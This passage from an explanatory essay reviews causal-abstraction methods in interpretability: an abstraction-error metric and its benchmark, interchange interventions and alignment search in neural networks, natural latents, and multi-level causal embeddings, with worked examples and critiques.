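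| Fault | CAE | CAE without the unmapped-variable test | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource affects the prey population | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Two unmapped variables form a backup path to the output | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step compensates | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| The high-level model adds a false arrow from the intermediate variable to the output | Detected | Detected | Detected |
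| The high-level rule is wrong only for states that ordinary inputs never produce | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The high-level model omits the arrow from the intermediate variable to the output | Detected | Detected | Missed |

The backup path shows why the unmapped variables matter. The output is m ∨ (a ⊕ b), so it is on if m is on or if exactly one of a and b is on. The path does nothing while a and b are equal, so a test that never intervenes on them cannot find it. But for states that ordinary inputs never produce, the extra test raised the error of the correct model and made the broken one harder to distinguish.

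With about 30 sampled interventions, CAE separated correct from broken versions almost every time in most systems. The gas needed more because its simulation is noisy. The required number depends mainly on how rare the mistake is. In the compiled neural network, which ranks the items in a list, the broken explanation went wrong only when the first item was the smallest. That happens with probability 1/ℓ in a list of ℓ items, and detecting the mistake 95% of the time took roughly 2.5·ℓ samples. By the same reasoning, a mistake on one input in a thousand takes about 3,000 samples to catch with 95% probability. Thirty samples are reasonable for finding common mistakes, but they would miss one this rare 97% of the time.

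CAE has a top-down and a bottom-up version, which can give different numbers. The top-down version samples a high-level intervention and then a low-level way to carry it out, while the bottom-up version samples low-level interventions directly. Both errors are zero for an exact match. In the averaging example, if we sample only the five settings of X and give every option equal weight, the top-down error is 0.11 and the bottom-up error is 0.20. The user of that heater should expect an error of 0.05, which differs from both because random sampling doesn't reflect how people actually carry out the interventions.

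CAE can also show where a model stops working. At low density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure from volume and temperature with an error of 0.023. The Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of the particles, had an error of 0.014. As the density increased, the ideal gas law's predictions got worse first, and eventually both models failed. The paper's low-density figures don't support its description of Van der Waals as slightly better in most conditions, because the ideal gas law had the lower error when predicting volume or temperature. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so small differences may not mean much.

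This is good evidence that a metric needs interventions, but weaker evidence that CAE will work on a new problem. The systems were chosen because they have clean explanations, and all their high-level models are deterministic. In several of them the state map is nearly trivial. The gas simulator, for instance, computes pressure, volume and temperature itself, and the test compares those numbers without intervening on the particles as unmapped variables. At most two of the ten systems have any unmapped variables to test, so most of the evidence for testing them comes from the first two small experiments. The detection rates also come from comparing many scores for a correct version with many for a broken one. Somebody with a single untested model has no correct version to compare it with, and must judge the model from its score alone.

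### Two ways a perfect score can mislead

An error of zero shows only that the two models agree on the tested inputs. The 2026 forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example in which a low-level model has two inputs that are always equal during testing, but only one of them causes the output. A high-level model that attributes the output to the wrong input still passes, because the check intervenes only on intermediate steps and never makes the inputs differ. It fails when the inputs are (0, 1) or (1, 0).

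One commenter proposed attaching the condition "the inputs are equal" to the high-level model. The author agreed that this would make the model's predictions correct, but not that it would make the model a good explanation of the mechanism. The condition seems enough for somebody who only wants answers to queries, provided it is kept with the model and somebody checks that it still holds. It isn't enough for somebody who wants to know what would happen in new situations. Another commenter pointed out that the problem is general, because for any finite set of tested inputs, one can construct a low-level model that agrees on all of them and behaves differently on the next input.

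The low-level model may also be wrong about the world. If a gas simulator has the wrong forces between its particles, a high-level model can match it perfectly and still mispredict the pressure in a real tank. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that checking one model against another never settles whether the models are right about the world. We can use the low-level model to decide whether a real action carries out a high-level intervention, but then we need to know whether the action carries out the low-level intervention, which seems to require a still lower-level model. They treat artificial neural networks as an exception, because the low-level model of a network is the network itself.

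The users of a high-level model need an explicit rule for which actions count as which interventions. If an action counts as an intervention only when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention, no experiment can refute a model that fits the undisturbed data. A looser rule, which counts more actions as interventions, can expose faults that the exact check misses. Suppose the low-level model is a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and the high-level model writes it as two binary digits that behave like independent fair coins. The allowed interventions set the number, and so both digits, and the match is exact. If someone sets the number to 1, both digits become 0. If any action that fixes the second digit at 0 counts as setting that digit, the high-level model wrongly predicts that the first digit is still a fair coin. One could reply that the person really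 set both digits, but that reply relies on a different rule, so the users have to agree on the rule before the experiment.

A bad low-level model can also make a good high-level one look worse than it is. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two causes add up to produce an effect, and some actions fix both causes at once. Under the same rule, such an action counts as setting the first cause alone, so the low-level model wrongly predicts that the second still varies. A high-level model with only the sum and the effect makes correct predictions for all these actions, even though it is not a τ-abstraction of the low-level model.

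## Finding high-level variables that work

So far, the high-level model and the state map τ have been given. In practice, people have to find them, and a search with too few constraints will match a high-level model to almost any system. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in neural networks, where the low-level model is fully known. As Geiger and colleagues point out, people can measure and set every internal value of a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy.

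### Swapping internal states

The usual test for a network is the interchange intervention, which copies internal values from one run into another. The benchmark above uses this intervention to measure interchange accuracy.

A version of a small network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows the steps. The network has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It should answer yes if the first two inputs are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. The first layer has four neurons:

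h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

Let a = h1 + h2 and b = h3 + h4. Each sum is 0 if its pair is equal and 1 if it isn't. The remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99·(a + b))

and the answer is yes when y is 0. The high-level model has a variable B1 for whether the first pair is equal, a variable B2 for whether the second pair is, and an output that is yes when B1 and B2 agree. Suppose a researcher guesses that h1 and h2 together hold B1:

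1. Run the network on a base input, say (0, 0, 1, 0). Here a = 0 and b = 1, so y = 0.01 and the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input, say (0, 1, 1, 1), and record h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite h1 and h2 with the recorded values. Now a = 1 and b = 1, so y = 0 and the answer is yes.
4. Do the same in the high-level model. Keep the base input, but give B1 the value it has for the source input, which is false. B2 is false as well, so the model predicts yes.

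The two answers agree. If the researcher had guessed that h1 alone holds B1, the copy would have changed nothing, so the network would still have answered no and the test would have exposed the mistake. Interchange accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the two answers agree.

Unlike this network, most networks spread a concept over many neurons that also have other functions. A distributed interchange intervention therefore first re-expresses a layer in new coordinates, using an invertible function called an alignment map. It then swaps some of the new coordinates and converts the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the alignment map by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after a swap match the high-level predictions as often as possible. This means the search fits part of τ to the same test that is used to check τ.

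### When the map is too free

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as they can for text and digital images.
- No two inputs lead to the same internal state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that produces it.
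- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every internal state identifies its input, an unrestricted map can act roughly like a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes the algorithm's variables, and writes them into the new coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map looks up an internal state that produces the answer the algorithm would give. The match is perfect, but the alignment map has carried out the algorithm's computation.

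The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. Their first task was the equality task above, with four short vectors in place of the four bits. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm with two equality variables became much worse at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer held the two equalities there. The drop disappeared with flexible non-linear maps. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. However, for an algorithm whose high-level variable was a copy of the first vector, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their maps.

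Their second task used the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Two people appear in a sentence, one of them gives something to the other, and the language model has to name the recipient. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which represents whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps gave a perfect match for untrained models of every size. The untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result.

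One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, as it should in a good test. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction appealing but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear search could miss.

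Another reply is to require that the map work on new data. The maps with perfect scores had already passed a test on new sentences with familiar names, but the learned map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. So holding back some of the data at random isn't enough. The held-back data should differ from the training data in some way that wouldn't break a real match.

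*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear maps can also mislead. Its example is an imagined language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. No other part of the model uses this neuron. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can link the two and make it look as if gender determines the verb.

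As a made-up example, let g be −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and let n be −1 for a singular subject. The model writes "are" when n is positive. The map's new coordinates are the sum g + n and the difference g − n, which amounts to a rotation and a change of scale. For "the man", the sum is −3 and the difference is −1. For "the woman", the sum is 1. Copying the woman's sum into the man's sentence gives g + n = 1 and g − n = −1, so n = 1 and the model writes "are". The opposite swap gives n = −3 and "is". Both results fit the false claim that women take plural verbs. In this example, a swap between two sentences about women would reveal the error, because it changes nothing and the model still writes "is", while the claim predicts "are".

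The problem also occurs in real models. The same paper reports that distributed alignment search found such features with linear maps in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence on its own. It is stronger evidence if the same search fails on an untrained network and on a high-level model known to be false.

### Grouping variables and their values

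Outside neural networks, people rarely have the low-level model. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) start from data on the low-level variables and some knowledge of which variables cause which. The user sorts the variables into groups, each of which becomes a high-level variable. The user then sorts each group's possible values into classes, which become the values of that high-level variable.

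In one of their examples, a study records the restaurant, the dish, its carbohydrates, fat and protein, and the customer's body mass index. A food scientist leaves out the restaurant and replaces the three nutrients with calories:

calories = 4·carbohydrates + 9·fat + 4·protein

90 g of carbohydrates and 40 g of fat both come to 360, so they fall into the same class. As with the aspirin doses, an exact match requires merged values to have the same effect in every context. Here, that effect is on body mass index. Also, no causal path may leave a group and return to it, because that would create a causal loop between groups.

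Once the groups are fixed, Xia and Bareinboim train a causal model built from neural networks directly on the high-level variables. It has to fit the available data and respect the assumed causal diagram. An economist could combine consumer spending, investment, government spending, imports and exports into GDP, and then ask the trained model how GDP affects average income. The hard part is still the grouping. A billion dollars of extra investment and a billion dollars of extra consumer spending may raise GDP equally and incomes unequally, and no amount of training on the merged variable would reveal this. (A variant of the method learns the high-level representation from the data, which makes it usable on images, where nobody can sort the pixels by hand.)

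### Learning the variables too

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, require less from the user. They assume that the low-level variables affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. For example, thousands of genes might act on one another through a few shared functions. Each factor is computed from some low-level variables and affects others. Skipping over the low-level variables gives a causal model of the factors alone, which they prove is a uniform transformation of the low-level model.

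The guarantee covers interventions on low-level variables. If a factor depends on three genes and someone fixes one of them, the factor still responds to the other two, so the high-level intervention changes the factor's equation but doesn't replace it with a constant. Setting the factor to a constant requires fixing everything it depends on. A user who wants to know what happens when a factor is set to 5 needs a low-level intervention that sets it to 5.

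To recover the factors from data, the method needs each factor to have anchors, meaning at least one low-level variable that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor drives. Nobody has to know which variables these are. This requirement is weaker than in constructive abstraction, where every low-level variable belongs to at most one group. With anchors, the low-level causal diagram determines how the factors are connected, apart from their labels. The factors' values are only partly determined. If each factor is a linear function of the variables that feed it, the method can recover a temperature but not whether its scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Without linearity, any reversible recoding of the values fits equally well.

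The paper also bounds the abstraction error, defined here as the average distance between the two routes over contexts and interventions. The bound is linear in the training objective, so a better fit to the data lowers it. It assumes that the learned equations never turn a small change in their inputs into an arbitrarily large change in the output.

On simulated systems where one or both kinds of equation were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. The baseline for comparison is high, because mixing the true factors with a random rotation still gave about 0.64 to 0.70 in the cases reported. The learned factors scored 0.73 to 0.93 in those cases, so the method clearly beat that baseline in some and only barely in others. When all the equations were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that also detects non-linear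 relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6, and looked for three factors among the 96 neurons of each. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On the non-linear measure, divisibility by 3 reached only 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7. The networks may be using another method that happens to work up to a million. The experiment didn't set the factors and watch the output, so it doesn't show how the factors affect the output, only what they correlate with. The user still has to supply the number of factors, and the theory assumes that this number is correct.

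### Natural latents

Wentworth's own approach keeps the information about one part of a system that is still relevant far away, and discards the rest. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into two conditions. Let X1 and X2 be two parts of a system, such as two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies both:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X1 and X2 are independent.
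- **Redundancy:** X1 alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X2 alone.

Temperature approximately satisfies both conditions. Either region alone is enough to estimate it very precisely, and once it is known, the particles in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

The main theorem concerns two variables that each satisfy one condition. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ can be worked out from either of them, then Λ determines Λ′. The reason is that X1 and X2 share everything there is to know about Λ′, and all the information they share goes through Λ. For approximate conditions, let ε_med be the information in bits that X1 and X2 still share once Λ is known. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty that remains about Λ′ after seeing only one of the two parts. Then

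uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ ≤ ε_med + 2·ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is whether the first batch has more heads or more tails. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, so knowing it leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about Λ′. The bound includes two redundancy terms of this size, so the bias determines Λ′ to within about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines Λ′ exactly, only one of those terms is needed, and the bound improves to 0.058 bits.

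A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator determines it. This gives one precise version of the smallest map in Wentworth's original list of questions, and it also helps with translation. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and that each uses a variable that mediates between X1 and X2. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. She needs redundancy because Bob might use X1 or X2 itself, so her variable must be a function of each.

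A natural latent may not exist. Suppose two sensors each report the same hidden coin flip, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Any combination of readings can occur, so no fact about the flip follows with certainty from either reading. Only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly, and a constant doesn't explain why the sensors usually agree. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate. Their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so they advise combining many small parts into a few large ones. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, which is a choice about abstraction.

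The gap is larger for causal queries, because both conditions concern only a probability distribution, not the effects of interventions. Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 always equals it. The shared value is a natural latent whether X1 causes X2, X2 causes X1, or something else causes both, but setting X1 changes X2 only in the first case. A natural latent is still a good candidate for a high-level variable, but somebody has to supply the equations and measure the abstraction error under interventions.

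### Combining several maps

Wentworth also asked how people can use several maps together. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) gives a formal answer for causal models. In an ordinary abstraction, the low-level model has to account for every high-level variable. In an embedding, it has to account for only some of them, so several low-level models can each account for part of the same high-level model.

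In their example, two research groups model a forest. The first group's model includes hunters, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and the second's includes wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The coarse model contains humans, predators, deer and squirrels. Adding the two species of deer gives the second group's deer count, and adding wolves and eagles gives its predator count. The coarse model leaves out the first group's berry bushes. Each embedding has its own error, the largest distance between the two routes for the variables it covers. The causal links among those variables, including indirect ones, must also correspond.

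Even if both errors are zero, the coarse model may not be unique. Suppose one detailed model contains two unconnected fair coins, X and Y, and another contains Y and Z, also fair and unconnected. A coarse model in which all three are unconnected matches both. So does one in which Z copies X, because neither detailed model includes both X and Z. Setting X affects Z only in the second coarse model. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the coarse model is unique if the embeddings together constrain every causal link and every hidden common cause.

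Embeddings can also combine data. In a simulation of the forest, Schooltink and Zennaro drew 2,000 records for the first group and 4,000 for the second, and estimated how deer and squirrel numbers vary together. The error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, was 0.34 for the first dataset, 0.77 for the second and 0.22 for the two combined. The improvement is encouraging, but the number of records can't fully explain it, because the larger dataset had a higher error than the smaller one.

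They also used the combined data to estimate how human and predator numbers vary together, which neither group had recorded. The method fills in each missing value from the two most similar records. This always produces an estimate, but the estimate needs outside support because, as in the coin example, the data may fit several relationships between humans and predators equally well.
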